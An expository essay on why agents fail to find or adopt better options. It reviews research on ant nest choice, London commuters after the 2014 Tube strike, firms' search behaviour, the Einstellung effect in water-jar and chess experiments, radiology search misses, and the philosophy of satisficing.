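Once a move is under way, a colony is much less likely to choose a better nest. For *Moving targets* (2007), Franks, Hooper and colleagues destroyed the nests of 36 colonies and offered each a mediocre new one. Five minutes after the ants began carrying nestmates there, the researchers added a good nest. Ten colonies switched to it, 20 stayed with the mediocre nest and 6 split between the two. When both nests were available from the start, 28 of 48 colonies chose the good one. When the nest added later was no better than the first, none of 33 colonies moved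 entirely to it, so colonies didn't switch just because a nest was new.

In a related test, the chosen nest became worse than the alternative during the move, and only 4 of 27 colonies switched. Franks and colleagues infer that ants respond more readily to a late improvement in another nest than to a decline in the one they have chosen. But the difference between 10 of 36 colonies and 4 of 27 is small enough to be due to chance.

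### Commuters after a Tube strike

On the evening of 4 February 2014, workers on the London Underground began a 48-hour strike. It closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of that time, and many commuters had to find another way to get to work. By the morning of 7 February, every station was open again. If commuters had already been using their best routes, they should all have gone back to those routes.

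Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, checked this with four weeks of records from Oyster cards, the rechargeable cards passengers use to pay. The records show where and when each passenger entered and left the network. Larcom and colleagues selected 18,113 cards whose owners travelled between 7 and 10 a.m. on every ordinary working day and on at least one strike day. Before the strike, these commuters made their usual journey, with the same first and last stations, about 84 percent of the time on average.

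The main comparison was between commuters who changed their journey during the strike, about 78 percent of the observations, and those who didn't. After the strike, the share of mornings on which commuters made their usual journey fell by 5.7 percentage points more in the first group than in the second.

To estimate how many people had switched for good, Larcom and colleagues looked at 6,946 commuters who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike. On 14 February, the last working day in the data, the share making a different journey was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had changed their journey because of the strike than among the rest. People who have never varied their journey can only become less regular, with or without a strike, so the comparison is necessary.

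This figure may be too high. People who found another route during the strike may have been more adaptable to begin with, even if they had never shown it. Commuters didn't choose which stations closed, so comparing those whose usual first or last station closed with everyone else is fairer. The share of switchers was only 2.6 percentage points higher among those whose station closed. But this estimate is probably too low, because some people in the comparison group had to change route when the station where they changed trains closed, and the cards don't record changes of train.

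Commuters who start and finish on the same line seldom change trains, so they provide a useful check. Among them, usual journeys fell by 4.1 points in the first comparison and 2.1 in the second, compared with 5.7 and 0.9 in the full sample. The strike probably led a few percent of regular commuters to switch, and about 5 percent is the top of the range.

Commuters who had changed their journey during the strike cut their travel time by an average of about 1 percent more than the others, or about 20 seconds of a 32-minute journey. This average includes those who went back to their old route. If the whole saving came from the 5 percent who switched, they saved nearly seven minutes each way on average.

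A switcher may also have gained a less crowded train or a nicer walk to the office, which the cards don't record. The data end six working days after normal service resumed, when some people may still have been experimenting, and others may have returned to their old routes later.

### Why commuters had not found the better routes

The Underground map was one obstacle. It shows the order of stations along each line but distorts the distances between them, particularly between stations on different lines. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only 260 metres apart, and passengers still take the train from one to the other.

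Larcom and colleagues measured the map's distortion around each station by comparing true distances with map distances for all stations within two kilometres. If the map had misled people, those who lived or worked where it was most distorted should have learned more from the strike. This pattern appeared at both ends of the journey in the comparison based on station closures, but less consistently in the other comparisons.

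The map also doesn't show how fast the trains run. Average speeds range from about 15 kilometres an hour on the Hammersmith & City line to 47 on the Waterloo & City line. Commuters who had used slow lines seemed more likely to switch after the strike, although the evidence for this is weaker.

Commuters with imperfect information may still have searched enough, because a person who knows that the map is unreliable may decide that looking for a better route isn't worth the trouble. Larcom and colleagues tested this explanation with Weitzman's rule, under which a commuter should try another route if the expected gain outweighs the trouble of trying it.

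Larcom and colleagues took the expected gain to be 40 seconds a day, the average saving in both directions. They valued time using a study by Stutzer and Frey, in which cutting a commute by 44 minutes a day is worth about 35 percent of monthly income. With an average London income of about £26,000 a year after tax, a discount rate of 4 percent a year and a gain that lasts four years, the saving is worth about £380 today. So a commuter who was searching optimally would have tried the best untried route for one day only if paid more than £380. Larcom and colleagues found this implausible.

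The £380 figure depends on a generous value of time. Forty seconds every working day for four years is less than 12 hours, so £380 is about £33 an hour, more than twice what the average Londoner took home for an hour's work. At £15 an hour, the gain would be about £160. The comparison based on station closures also puts the time saved at half as much, which would reduce the gain to about £80. That is still a lot to give up to avoid one unfamiliar journey, though more reasonable if a commuter would need several attempts to find a good route.

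Risk doesn't explain the gap. Suppose a new route has a one-in-ten chance of making a commuter late, and the commuter would pay £50 to avoid being late. The risk adds £5 to the cost of trying it, and the commuter could avoid most of that by leaving early or trying the route on the way home. Discomfort doesn't explain the gap either, because people who tried another route during the strike did so in unusually crowded conditions, and some kept it anyway.

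Impatience may matter more than Larcom and colleagues allow. They considered a commuter who counts everything after today at 70 percent of its value, and found that the gain would still be worth £270. But this compares trying a route today with never trying it, and the commuter may instead compare today with tomorrow. Waiting a day loses less than 40p of benefit and makes the effort seem 30 percent smaller, because the effort then falls after today. If the commuter would pay more than about 90p to avoid the effort, tomorrow always looks like the better day to try. Such a commuter could keep a worse route for years while intending to look for a better one.

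Habit may also explain why commuters had kept their old routes. Larcom and colleagues quote the transport researcher Phil Goodwin, who wrote in 1977 that travellers don't work out their journey afresh each morning and probably reconsider it only after some large change. A commuter who isn't considering other routes doesn't weigh the expected gain from searching against the time and effort it would take. Larcom and colleagues do make a good argument that habit doesn't explain why commuters kept their new routes, since two days is too short to form a habit and many people went on trying different routes before they settled, but this argument doesn't apply to the old routes.

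Finally, the calculation assumes that commuters' beliefs about untried routes match the savings in the data. A commuter who was confident that no other route could be faster would have no reason to look for one. Larcom and colleagues mention such pessimism as a possible reason for the lack of experimentation, and the results on map distortion support it. In the 2017 version, they conclude only that search costs *alone* are unlikely to explain why commuters kept to their old routes. This is reasonable, because the data can't separate mistaken beliefs from habit or procrastination, and any of these could make a small search cost enough to stop people from looking.

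Larcom and colleagues also argue that the strike benefited commuters as a whole. Those who changed their journey lost an average of 4.5 minutes each way on strike days, or 18 minutes over the two days. At an average saving of 40 seconds a day, they would recover this in 27 working days if the saving lasted. But the study leaves out everyone who stayed at home, walked or cycled on both strike days, and their losses could have been larger.

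### Firms that miss their targets and firms with money to spare

An outside disruption makes people search whether or not they are satisfied, but the best-known theory of search by firms makes dissatisfaction the main cause. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described firms as having aspiration levels for goals such as profit, sales and market share, based on their own past results and those of comparable firms. Managers look for a remedy when a result falls below its aspiration level, or when they expect it to. Cyert and March called this problemistic search.

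Such a search is narrow. Managers look first near the symptom and near what the firm already does, so if sales fall they begin with the sales department. They widen the search only if this doesn't work, and they stop when they find a solution. Their training and hopes also influence where they look. A firm that searches this way often restores its old level of performance without learning how much better it could have done.

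Cyert and March described another kind of search, done by firms that are doing well. Such a firm builds up slack, meaning resources beyond what it needs to keep its owners, workers and customers from leaving. Slack can pay for projects that nobody would approve if money were tight. Later writers call this slack search. It doesn't have to solve an urgent problem, so it can go further from the firm's present business, but it may produce nothing useful.

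Success therefore has two opposite effects on search. A firm that aims for a return of 8 percent and earns 12 has less reason to search, because it has no shortfall to correct, but it has more money to search with. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

Henrich Greve (1998), in *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change*, studied format changes at radio stations in the United States, such as a switch from country music to news. He compared each station's audience share with two aspiration levels, its own earlier share and the share of other stations in its market. Stations were less likely to change format when they were doing better, and this likelihood fell more steeply above the aspiration level than below it. An agent that only weighed costs against gains would also search less as its results improved, but it would have no reason to respond differently above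 and below last year's result. The change in slope is therefore some evidence that managers use a target.

A station far below its target was not much more likely to change than one slightly below it. Low performance gives managers a reason to change, but they may lack money or fear making things worse.

In *A Behavioral Theory of R&D Expenditures and Innovations* (2003), Greve studied search (research spending) separately from action (launching innovations) at Japanese shipbuilders. Firms spent more on research when their performance was low and also when they had spare resources. They were more likely to launch innovations when their performance was low. Success thus seems to let a firm pay for research while making its managers less willing to act on the results. Similarly, an ant colony can explore while it has a good nest and use what it has learned only after losing that nest.

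In their review *Renewing Research on Problemistic Search*, Hart Posen, Thomas Keil and colleagues (2018) pointed out that researchers studying firms have mostly measured performance and later changes, and have paid little attention to the search in between. If a radio station keeps its format, those measures don't show whether it never looked for another or looked carefully and found nothing better. The ant experiments avoid this problem, because Doran and colleagues could count scouting trips even though the ants had no other nest to move to.

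Outside constraints may also make a profitable firm search for a better policy. In 1991 the economist Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules can lead firms to find improvements they had overlooked, sometimes valuable enough to cover the cost of obeying the rules. Critics asked why a firm that wants profits would need a regulator to point out where it was wasting money. Larcom and colleagues think the strike makes Porter's idea more plausible. Commuters missed better routes even though they had a free journey planner, and most business problems are harder and have no such planner.

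The comparison between commuters and firms is limited because a firm can pay people to look for improvements full time or copy its competitors, and may lose business to them if it doesn't improve, while a commuter loses only some time and may never know it. Adam Jaffe and colleagues, whom Larcom and colleagues quote, also pointed out in 1995 that a firm has limited resources for search, so if regulation makes it look in one place, it may look less in another. Finding a saving after a new rule therefore doesn't prove that the rule helped, because the firm might have found a larger one elsewhere. This objection applies less to the strike study, because few commuters with a fixed routine were likely to have been testing other routes at the time.

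### What starts a new search

The three triggers differ most when an agent's own policy keeps working and a better one appears. Suppose an agent's policy is worth 70 points a day and one worth 80 becomes available nearby. An ant colony that always has a few scouts out has a good chance of finding the better policy. A commuter with a settled routine will probably find it only when something blocks the usual route. A firm with a fixed target of 60 is already above its target and may never look, unless it uses some of its slack to search.

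Continuous scouting uses resources every day, even when there is nothing to find. If it takes 2 points a day and the agent would otherwise wait 500 days for a disruption to reveal the better policy, finding that policy at once gains 5,000 points, as much as 2,500 days of scouting would use. Scouting would not be worthwhile if improvements were much rarer than one every 2,500 days or too small to justify a move. *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality of a fluctuating resource* describes a small minority of workers in each colony that always seem to be looking for better nests. Rock ants' nests don't last, so what the scouts learn is likely to be useful even if the colony doesn't move at once.

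A colony can send 3 percent of its ants down another route while the rest keep to the known one. A commuter can only take one route at a time, but he could try a different one on one morning in thirty. Over a year the effort would be about the same, but it would all fall on a few mornings, and each time he would give up a journey that he knows works. A firm is more like the colony, since a small research team can look for alternatives while everyone else carries on.

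Disruption makes people search without requiring any foresight from them, even if they are sure they have nothing to learn. But it comes at arbitrary times and forces everybody to search, including the large majority who already have a good route. Before 2014, the last strike to affect the whole Underground had been in 2010. Larcom and colleagues suggest that journey-planning apps could instead encourage people to try other routes, which would be much cheaper than closing stations.

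Missing a target prompts agents to search when they have a problem, but often when they have little to spend on solving it. Larcom and colleagues give the example of the high jumper Dick Fosbury, who was falling behind his rivals when he tried a new technique. It raised his personal best by half a foot in one day, and he later won an Olympic gold medal with it. The example was chosen because it succeeded, and most struggling athletes who change their technique don't win gold medals. Whether an agent searches also depends on where its target comes from. Fosbury could see that others were jumping higher, but an athlete who compared himself only with his own past results might have been content. Similarly, a firm whose target depends on its competitors' profits can become dissatisfied with a policy that works as well as ever once a competitor finds a better one.

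## How a first solution hides better ones

An agent may start searching again because it missed a target or because a strike closed its station, and still fail to find a better policy. Suppose its current policy is worth 40 and it could find one worth 80. It may stop searching too early, or spend its time on variations of its current policy. It may also consider only one kind of change, such as adding something, when the policy worth 80 requires removing something.

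In all three cases the agent ends up with 40, so an observer who sees only the result may conclude that it stopped too early. More time or a higher reward can help an agent that did stop too early, but neither does much for one that keeps looking at the wrong options. For example, if the best addition is worth 60, an agent that considers only additions will never reach 80, however long it searches.

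### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water using three jars of known size. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, describe a problem in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour from it into the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice:

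127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After several problems of this kind, Luchins offered jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked people to measure out 20. The familiar routine works, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 also gives 20. Many people still used the longer routine. This is an example of the Einstellung effect, named after a German word for a mental set, in which a familiar solution comes to mind and keeps a person from finding a better one.

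*Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that after five training problems, more than 80 percent of participants missed the short method on the next two problems. Sticking with the routine could have been a sensible way to save effort on those two, since it still worked, but 64 percent then failed a problem that only the short method could solve. In a control group without the training problems, 5 percent failed it. Part of that gap may come from practice with the short method, because the control group had started with the two problems that allowed it.

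Luchins believed that the number of training problems made no difference beyond the first. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this with 81 students, who solved between 0 and 40 training problems. They then received two problems that could be solved by either method, one that required the short method, and two more that could be solved by either.

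| Number of training problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both of the first two | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the problem that required it | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both of the last two | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

After a single training problem, most students overlooked the short method while the long one still worked. It took far more training before they failed to find the short method when the long one didn't work. After five training problems, all of these students solved the problem that 64 percent of Luchins's participants had failed to solve, and most failed only after forty. The groups averaged fewer than 14 students, so the percentages are rough, and students who had just solved forty similar problems may have failed simply because they were bored.

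Practice also made the long routine faster. Students took about 41 seconds on the last of five training problems but 18 seconds on the last of forty. As the routine gets faster, a shortcut saves less time, so there is less reason to look for one. That could justify ignoring the short method on problems that either method could solve, but it wouldn't justify giving up on a problem that the routine couldn't solve.

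### Chess experts who kept looking

People in the jar experiments may not have been looking for a shorter method, so Bilalić and colleagues told chess players to find the shortest win, gave them unlimited time and asked them to think aloud.

In the first position, White could force checkmate in five moves by a smothered mate, a famous sequence in which White sacrifices the queen so that a black piece blocks its own king's escape. White could also force a less familiar mate in three, which begins with the same queen check. The queen then moves to h6 and mates on h7 or g7, as Bilalic (2010) sets out move by move. The control position was the same except that a black bishop stood on h5 instead of c6. From h5 it guarded the square White's knight needed for the smothered mate, but the mate in three still worked.

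Experts who missed the mate in three in the first position went on to the control position. Weaker players saw only the control position. The table gives the share of each group that found the mate in three, with skill in standard deviations above the average rated player.

| Players | Skill | Smothered mate possible | Smothered mate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
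| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

Every grandmaster found the mate in three even when the smothered mate was possible. When the other experts had the smothered mate to distract them, they did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker who didn't. Three standard deviations is 600 rating points, and a player that much weaker would have almost no chance in a game against the stronger one.

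This estimate is rough, because only two of the Masters found the shorter mate and two groups that both score zero may not be equally good. The mistake would also have been harmless in a real game, because a mate in five wins as surely as a mate in three.

A second experiment had neither weakness. Other experts had five minutes to find the best move in each of four positions, where a familiar move gave White a clear advantage and a less familiar one gave a larger one. The strongest group, of International Masters and grandmasters, found the better move 92 percent of the time, Masters 69 percent and Candidate Masters 35 percent. When the positions were changed so that the familiar move no longer worked, players three standard deviations weaker than each group scored 91, 66 and 47 percent. The familiar move therefore reduced the experts' performance by about three standard deviations, as in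 the first experiment, but in positions where the loss would have mattered.

People who already know the better solution tend to overestimate how easy it is to find. Twelve other experts who saw both solutions to the first position predicted that 74 percent of Masters and 59 percent of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one, but only 18 percent of Masters and no Candidate Masters did.

### Where the players looked

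All the experts in the first experiment noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. Those who found the mate in three took a median of 7 to 10 more seconds, depending on their level, and those who didn't find it gave up after 8 or 9. Persistence therefore doesn't explain why only some of them found it.

*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a later review by the same researchers, describes how they recorded eye movements to find out what the unsuccessful players were doing in those seconds. Five Candidate Masters looked at the position with both solutions, and none found the mate in three. They said they were looking for a shorter win, but they kept looking back at the squares involved in the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the mate in three. A second group, who saw only the control position, at first divided their attention about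 equally between the important squares and others, then concentrated on the important ones shortly before they announced the solution.

Bilalić and colleagues conclude that a player's first idea, here the smothered mate, directs attention toward information that supports it and away from information that suggests an alternative. The players still believe they are searching with an open mind. One player who learned that the quick mate had been available in the first position protested that it must have been a different problem.

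Some players may also have missed the better solution because they stopped early. The Candidate Masters in the first experiment gave up after about 8 seconds of further search, while experts who started with the control position took 37 seconds to find the mate in three, according to the review. With more time, some of the Candidate Masters might have succeeded. (This comparison needs caution, because Bilalić and McLeod give 37 seconds as the time the players spent on the position with *both* solutions.) But time can't be the whole explanation, because players who had already seen the smothered mate took 78 seconds to solve the control position, about twice as long as those who started with it, even though they already knew most of the position and could no longer use the familiar solution.

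A better solution can also hide others. In a 1990 study by Pertti Saariluoma, which Bilalić and colleagues describe, 10 of 12 chess players used a smothered mate and overlooked two shorter wins. Half the players then practised one of the shorter wins, and half practised the other. When they returned to the original position, each group found the win it had practised and missed the other.

Rejecting a plan once can also lead people to reject it again after it has become good. In their third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues tested 12 specialists in a particular line of play. A standard plan worked in the first position but failed in the second because of one detail. In the third position the detail was still there, but other changes had made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters saw that it worked again, and none of the other seven players did. Most of the players mentioned the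 plan but dismissed it, because they gave too much weight to the detail that had just led them to reject it.

### When the familiar move is a blunder

A familiar idea is less of an obstacle when it is clearly bad. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, recorded the eye movements of 17 experts and 17 novices who had up to three minutes to choose White's best move. In four of the twelve positions, a move in one corner looked like the start of a familiar checkmate that didn't work, and the best move was elsewhere on the board. The familiar move still improved White's position in one of these four and was a blunder in the other three.

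Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose the familiar move when it was good but not best. No expert chose it when it was a blunder, and most novices also avoided it.

Players who chose the good familiar move kept looking at the corner of the board where it was. The nine experts who found the best move gradually looked away from that corner, as did both experts and novices when the familiar move was a blunder. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder shows players they need another idea, whereas an advantageous move does not. A good-enough policy can therefore make a better one harder to find than a failing policy would.

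The comparison rests on a single position with a good familiar move. The best move in that position may have been harder to find for some other reason, and unlike the earlier experiments, this one had no version with the familiar move disabled. Some players also misjudged the familiar move. Six of the 16 who chose it hadn't ruled out that it led to checkmate, and a player who believes it does has no reason to look for a better move.

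Gaze is also an imperfect measure of fixation on a first idea. A player may look at a move to check it after deciding on it, in which case the decision caused the gaze. The experts who found the best move looked back at the familiar corner more often than the others did, but for less time on each look. Their comments suggest that some were working out how the new move would help the pieces there. A researcher who measured only total looking time could have mistaken this useful planning for fixation.

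### A second abnormality on an X-ray

In a related problem, radiologists who find one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss another. Researchers in the 1960s supposed that radiologists stopped searching because the first find satisfied them, and the error became known as satisfaction of search. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence and cites an estimate that such errors make up as much as a third of certain kinds of reading error.

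The chess players were looking for a better alternative to their first solution, whereas a radiologist who looks for a second abnormality is trying to add to the first. A chess player needs only one move, so the mate in three would replace the mate in five. A radiologist has to find everything, so finding a fracture isn't enough if there is also a tumour, and the fracture is just as important after the tumour is found. The radiology studies show how one discovery affects the search for another, but they don't show that people accept inferior options.

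In 1991 Kevin Berbaum and colleagues tested whether radiologists miss abnormalities because they stop searching once they find one, as subjects in choice experiments often stop once an option meets their threshold. They compared how long radiologists spent on chest X-rays with one abnormality and with several. Radiologists who stopped at the first find would spend less time on images with several, because they would usually find one sooner. For example, if a radiologist scans at a steady pace and needs 60 seconds to cover an image, finding a single abnormality in a random place takes 30 seconds on average, but finding the first of two takes only 20. The radiologists spent about the same total time on both kinds of image, so they must usually have gone on searching.

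Spending the same total time on an image doesn't prove that a radiologist searched as thoroughly after finding the first abnormality. If examining and reporting it takes ten seconds, that leaves ten seconds less to look for others. A later study by Samuel and colleagues did find shorter searches when there were several abnormalities, but it limited radiologists to 30 seconds, and they ran out of time on more than 80 percent of images.

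Eye-tracking gives better evidence against the idea that people simply stop searching early. In laboratory tasks where people look for T shapes among L shapes, they seldom stop immediately after finding the first T. In Samuel and colleagues' study, radiologists had looked directly at about 90 percent of the abnormalities they missed, but either didn't recognise them or decided they were harmless. The chess players, by contrast, hardly looked at the squares they needed.

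### Rival explanations for the missed target

Adamo and colleagues set out three explanations, and each has some support. Satisfaction still explains part of the effect. People who searched for less time after finding the first target were more likely to miss the second, even after the researchers allowed for how well each person could sustain attention. Stothart and Brockmole sometimes asked people who had found one target whether they expected another, and those who expected one searched for longer. This correlation doesn't establish that the expectation caused the longer search, though a person who thinks a second target is unlikely has less reason to look for it.

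Another explanation is that finding one item makes people look for more like it. In a simulated baggage check with nearly a hundred kinds of forbidden item, people missed a second item less often when it resembled the first in colour or category, and least often when the two were identical. The chess players' first idea similarly drew their attention to whatever fitted it. But people still missed some identical items, so looking for similar items can't explain every error.

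The remaining explanation is that the first target uses up attention and working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. People are especially likely to miss a second target if their eyes land on it 0.2 to 0.5 seconds after looking at the first. They also miss it more often when other objects crowd it, although crowding didn't make a lone target harder to find in the same study. They miss it less often if the first target disappears from the screen once they have found it.

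Adamo and colleagues combine these explanations in a new theory. They argue that a target, once found, becomes a template in working memory, which makes similar targets easier to notice and leaves less capacity for recognising others. The template fades over time, which would explain why people who search for longer miss fewer targets. The theory fits the existing results, but researchers have barely tested its new predictions.

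The size of the effect depends partly on how researchers calculate it. People tend to find the easier of two targets first, so the one that remains is harder than average, and they would miss it more often even if the first find had no influence. Becker and colleagues worked out how often people should find the second target if the two finds were independent. Let a be the share of two-target displays in which people find the faint target, and let s be the share of displays with both targets found in which the faint one comes second. Once people have found the conspicuous target first, their expected success rate for the faint one simplifies to

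as/(as + 1 − a)

If a is 0.7 and s is 0.8, the expected rate is 65 percent. A researcher who compared an observed rate of 65 percent with the overall 70 percent would report an effect that didn't exist. In one set of data, this correction reduced the effect from 1.63 to 0.95 standard deviations, which is still large, so finding the first does interfere with finding the second.

### Changes that people don't think of

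A person can also search hard among one kind of change and never consider another. In *People Systematically Overlook Subtractive Changes* (2021), Adams, Converse and colleagues asked people to strengthen a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block at one corner. Participants earned a dollar if they succeeded but lost ten cents for each brick they added. The best solution was to remove the block, so that the roof rested on the wider layer below. About 41 percent of participants did this, compared with about 61 percent when the instructions mentioned that removing bricks was free.

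The reminder didn't change the payoffs. It may have told some participants that they were allowed to remove bricks. But in other tasks, people were more likely to find a subtractive solution when they had several chances to notice the weakness of adding, and less likely when they had to do something else at the same time. Neither change gave them permission to subtract, so both results suggest that many people fail to think of subtraction, even though they would prefer it if they did.

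Unlike the chess players' failure, this one doesn't require a particular solution to come first. People start with additions, and if one works, they may have no reason to try anything else. Some preferences for adding are deliberate, however. A manager may keep an unnecessary rule because removing it would offend the colleague who wrote it. The Lego task is convincing evidence of oversight because nobody had a stake in the extra block and participants lost money by leaving it there.

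### Which remedies help

General advice to be more careful has not helped much. According to Binz and Schulz (2021), Luchins tested several conditions that might change the Einstellung effect, including telling people to pay more attention. In a 1950 summary reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, he and Edith Luchins wrote that attempts to prevent the effect, or to weaken it once it had developed, had on the whole been quite ineffective. The researchers gave the chess players a more specific instruction, to find the shortest win, but most still missed it.

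Experiencing failure helps more. In Crooks and McNeil's experiment, 24 of the 81 students used the short method on both problems before the one that required it, and 44 used it on both problems afterwards. Every student received that problem, so extra practice could explain some of the improvement. The remedy also helped least the students who needed it most. More than half of those who had solved 40 training problems couldn't solve the problem meant to free them from the routine.

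Removing the first solution works best. Every expert who had missed the mate in three found it once the smothered mate was impossible. In the T and L task, when people saw a display again with the target they had found removed, they did as well on the remaining target as on displays with only one. The London strike similarly removed commuters' first solution by closing their usual stations.

Removing the first solution can be temporary. A radiologist can mark an abnormality, hide it on the screen and search the rest of the image, and Adamo and colleagues recommend research on this. Similarly, an agent could ask what it would do if its working policy were forbidden, while continuing to use that policy. Imagined removal may well have a weaker effect, though. The experiments actually removed the first solution, whereas a player who only imagines that the smothered mate is impossible can still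 see it on the board.

Several aids meant to help radiologists avoid these errors haven't worked well. Checklists didn't reduce the errors, whether used silently or aloud. Software that marks suspicious areas made no difference in one study, though another gave a different result. Images enhanced with dye made the errors more common, perhaps because the bright areas drew attention away from everything else.

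Radiologists made fewer of these errors when they described their search aloud as they read chest X-rays. Adamo and colleagues suggest that speaking made them more deliberate. But this doesn't always work. The chess players also spoke throughout and still missed the better move. Speaking aloud may help someone notice that they have skipped part of an image, but it is less likely to help someone who mistakenly believes they are considering alternatives.

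In the Lego task, a short reminder about subtraction raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points. Such a reminder is easy to give, but whoever writes it has to know which kind of option people are overlooking. A reminder wouldn't have helped the chess players unless it had named the right part of the board, which would have given away much of the answer.

Bilalić and colleagues favour more expertise as a remedy. In their second experiment, when the better move didn't come to mind immediately, the strongest players still found it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 13 of 24 for Masters and 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters. Stronger players may have known the better patterns more thoroughly, so this doesn't show that expertise makes people more flexible in general. Expertise is also a slow remedy, since even players three standard deviations above average found the better move in only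 about a third of these cases.

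## Whether it can be rational to decline a better option

The chess players who overlooked the mate in three wanted the shortest win and would have played it if they had seen it. An agent can instead see a better policy and decline it. Whether that can be rational depends partly on how much the agent knows.

Dynamic satisficing, in which an agent accepts a good enough option without knowing whether further search would find a better one, is easy to defend. An owner who accepts $17,000 for his house may miss a later offer of $20,000, but he may also avoid waiting months for an offer that never comes. As Tucker wrote in *How to think about satisficing* (2016), philosophers generally agree that people who don't know all their options may choose the best one they know of if it is good enough.

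In static satisficing, an agent chooses a good enough option while knowing that a better one is available. Ignorance can't justify this choice, and neither can the work of searching if the better option takes no more effort.

Searching further can itself be the better option. The agent described earlier loses 2 points per look and has a reservation value of 80. If it holds a policy worth 60 and knows all this, it knows that continuing is worth 80 on average and stopping is worth 60, even though it doesn't know which policy it would find next. If it stops anyway, it satisfices statically, because it has declined the better of two known choices. The easy defence doesn't apply to this agent, because it covers only agents that don't know whether more search would be worthwhile.

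### Five open offers

The philosophy paper *We Are Optimizers* describes a house sale in which the seller, Moe, has no reason to accept less than the best offer. He has five offers, each 20 percent higher than the last. No time passes between them, every buyer will honour an offer whenever Moe likes, and he knows all the amounts in advance. He cares only about the price and values each extra dollar as much as the one before.

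If the lowest offer is $10,000, the others are $12,000, $14,400, $17,280 and $20,736. Suppose Moe, like Simon's house owner, regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the $17,280 offer. He gives up $3,456 and saves no time or trouble.

The usual argument against him has four steps:

1. The fifth offer is better than the fourth.
2. If one option is better than another, an agent has some reason to choose it over the other.
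3. An agent that has a reason to choose the better option can rationally take the worse one only if some other consideration counts against the better one.
4. No other consideration counts against the fifth offer.

It follows that Moe's choice is irrational. The philosopher David Schmidtz supports the second step by pointing out that whatever makes an option superior is also a reason to choose it. The only reason to choose the fourth offer is its price, and the fifth offer's price is higher, so Moe has more reason to choose the fifth.

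### Moderation as a reason

Michael Slote, the best-known philosophical defender of satisficing, gave examples of people who reasonably turn down more of a good thing. One declines a snack that would do him some good, and another accepts less than the highest possible price for a house. On Tucker's reading, Slote agrees that such people always have a reason to take more, but he thinks that not needing more is a reason to decline, and that it can be enough to make declining rational. Slote would therefore say that something does count against the fifth offer.

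*We Are Optimizers* replies that if moderation makes up for the lost $3,456, the fourth offer is at least as good as the fifth once Moe counts everything he values, so he is optimising. If it doesn't, he still needs a reason to accept the remaining loss.

Tucker would disagree with part of this reply, because he thinks a reason for choosing an option need not make it better. Parents, for instance, may favour their own family while agreeing that another choice would do more good overall. But Moe's lack of need isn't separate from the value of the money in the same way. Saying that he doesn't need another $3,456 most naturally means that it would do him little good, and the example rules that out.

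*We Are Optimizers* reads Slote differently, as holding that a person's beliefs determine whether a choice is justified. Someone who thinks moderation is a virtue can justifiably settle for modest wealth, while someone who cares only about money can't. The paper objects that this would make almost any choice rational. A man going blind from overwork would be right to hold out for the greatest possible wealth, as long as he found that reasonable. This is a strong objection to such a view, since a standard that approves whatever people already find reasonable gives Moe no guidance.

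In his 1984 reply to Slote, Philip Pettit distinguished people who have a motive for taking less than the best from people who have none. He criticized the second group. If Moe ranks the fifth offer above the fourth, he has a reason to take the fifth and no reason to decline it.

### Reasons that permit without requiring

Tucker defends Moe by rejecting the third step of the argument, the claim that an agent can rationally take the worse option only if something counts against the better one. He thinks critics of satisficing have assumed this claim without arguing for it.

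Tucker separates two things a reason can do. A reason *requires* a choice if not making that choice would be wrong unless something else counted against it. The pain of an operation, for example, requires a person to refuse it unless there is a good reason to have it. A reason *justifies* a choice if it makes the choice acceptable unless something else counts against it. Critics assume that every reason to choose the better option does both. He finds little defence of this assumption beyond a remark by Shelly Kagan that a reason which only justifies is hard to imagine.

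Tucker proposes that the force of a reason changes at the threshold. A better option both justifies and requires switching when the current one isn't good enough, but only justifies it once the current one is. Moe must therefore prefer $17,280 to $14,400, but he may take or decline $20,736.

*We Are Optimizers* argues that Moe is inconsistent if he uses price to choose the fourth offer over the third but not to choose the fifth over the fourth. If Tucker is right, his view also answers this charge, because the force of price as a reason changes at $15,000 and so can differ between the two comparisons.

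Oddly, the proposal implies that Moe would have to accept one more dollar if he held an offer of $14,999, but could turn down another $5,736 if he held an offer of $15,000. Nothing about the money explains why he should suddenly be free to decline more of it. Tucker places the threshold at the point where a person is well off or flourishing, which is more natural for a whole life than for the price of a house.

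Another objection is that Moe has no reason to take the fourth offer. Tucker answers that $17,280 is a good reason to take it. The fifth offer includes the same money, so the money is also a reason to take the fifth offer and doesn't count against it. Tucker compares Moe to someone who can give 50 units of well-being to either Joe or Jack, and says the same reason, the 50 units, justifies either choice.

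This comparison shows that one reason can permit two different choices. But Joe and Jack would gain equally, whereas the fifth offer includes everything in the fourth plus $3,456. So the comparison doesn't establish that a reason can permit both choices when one is better.

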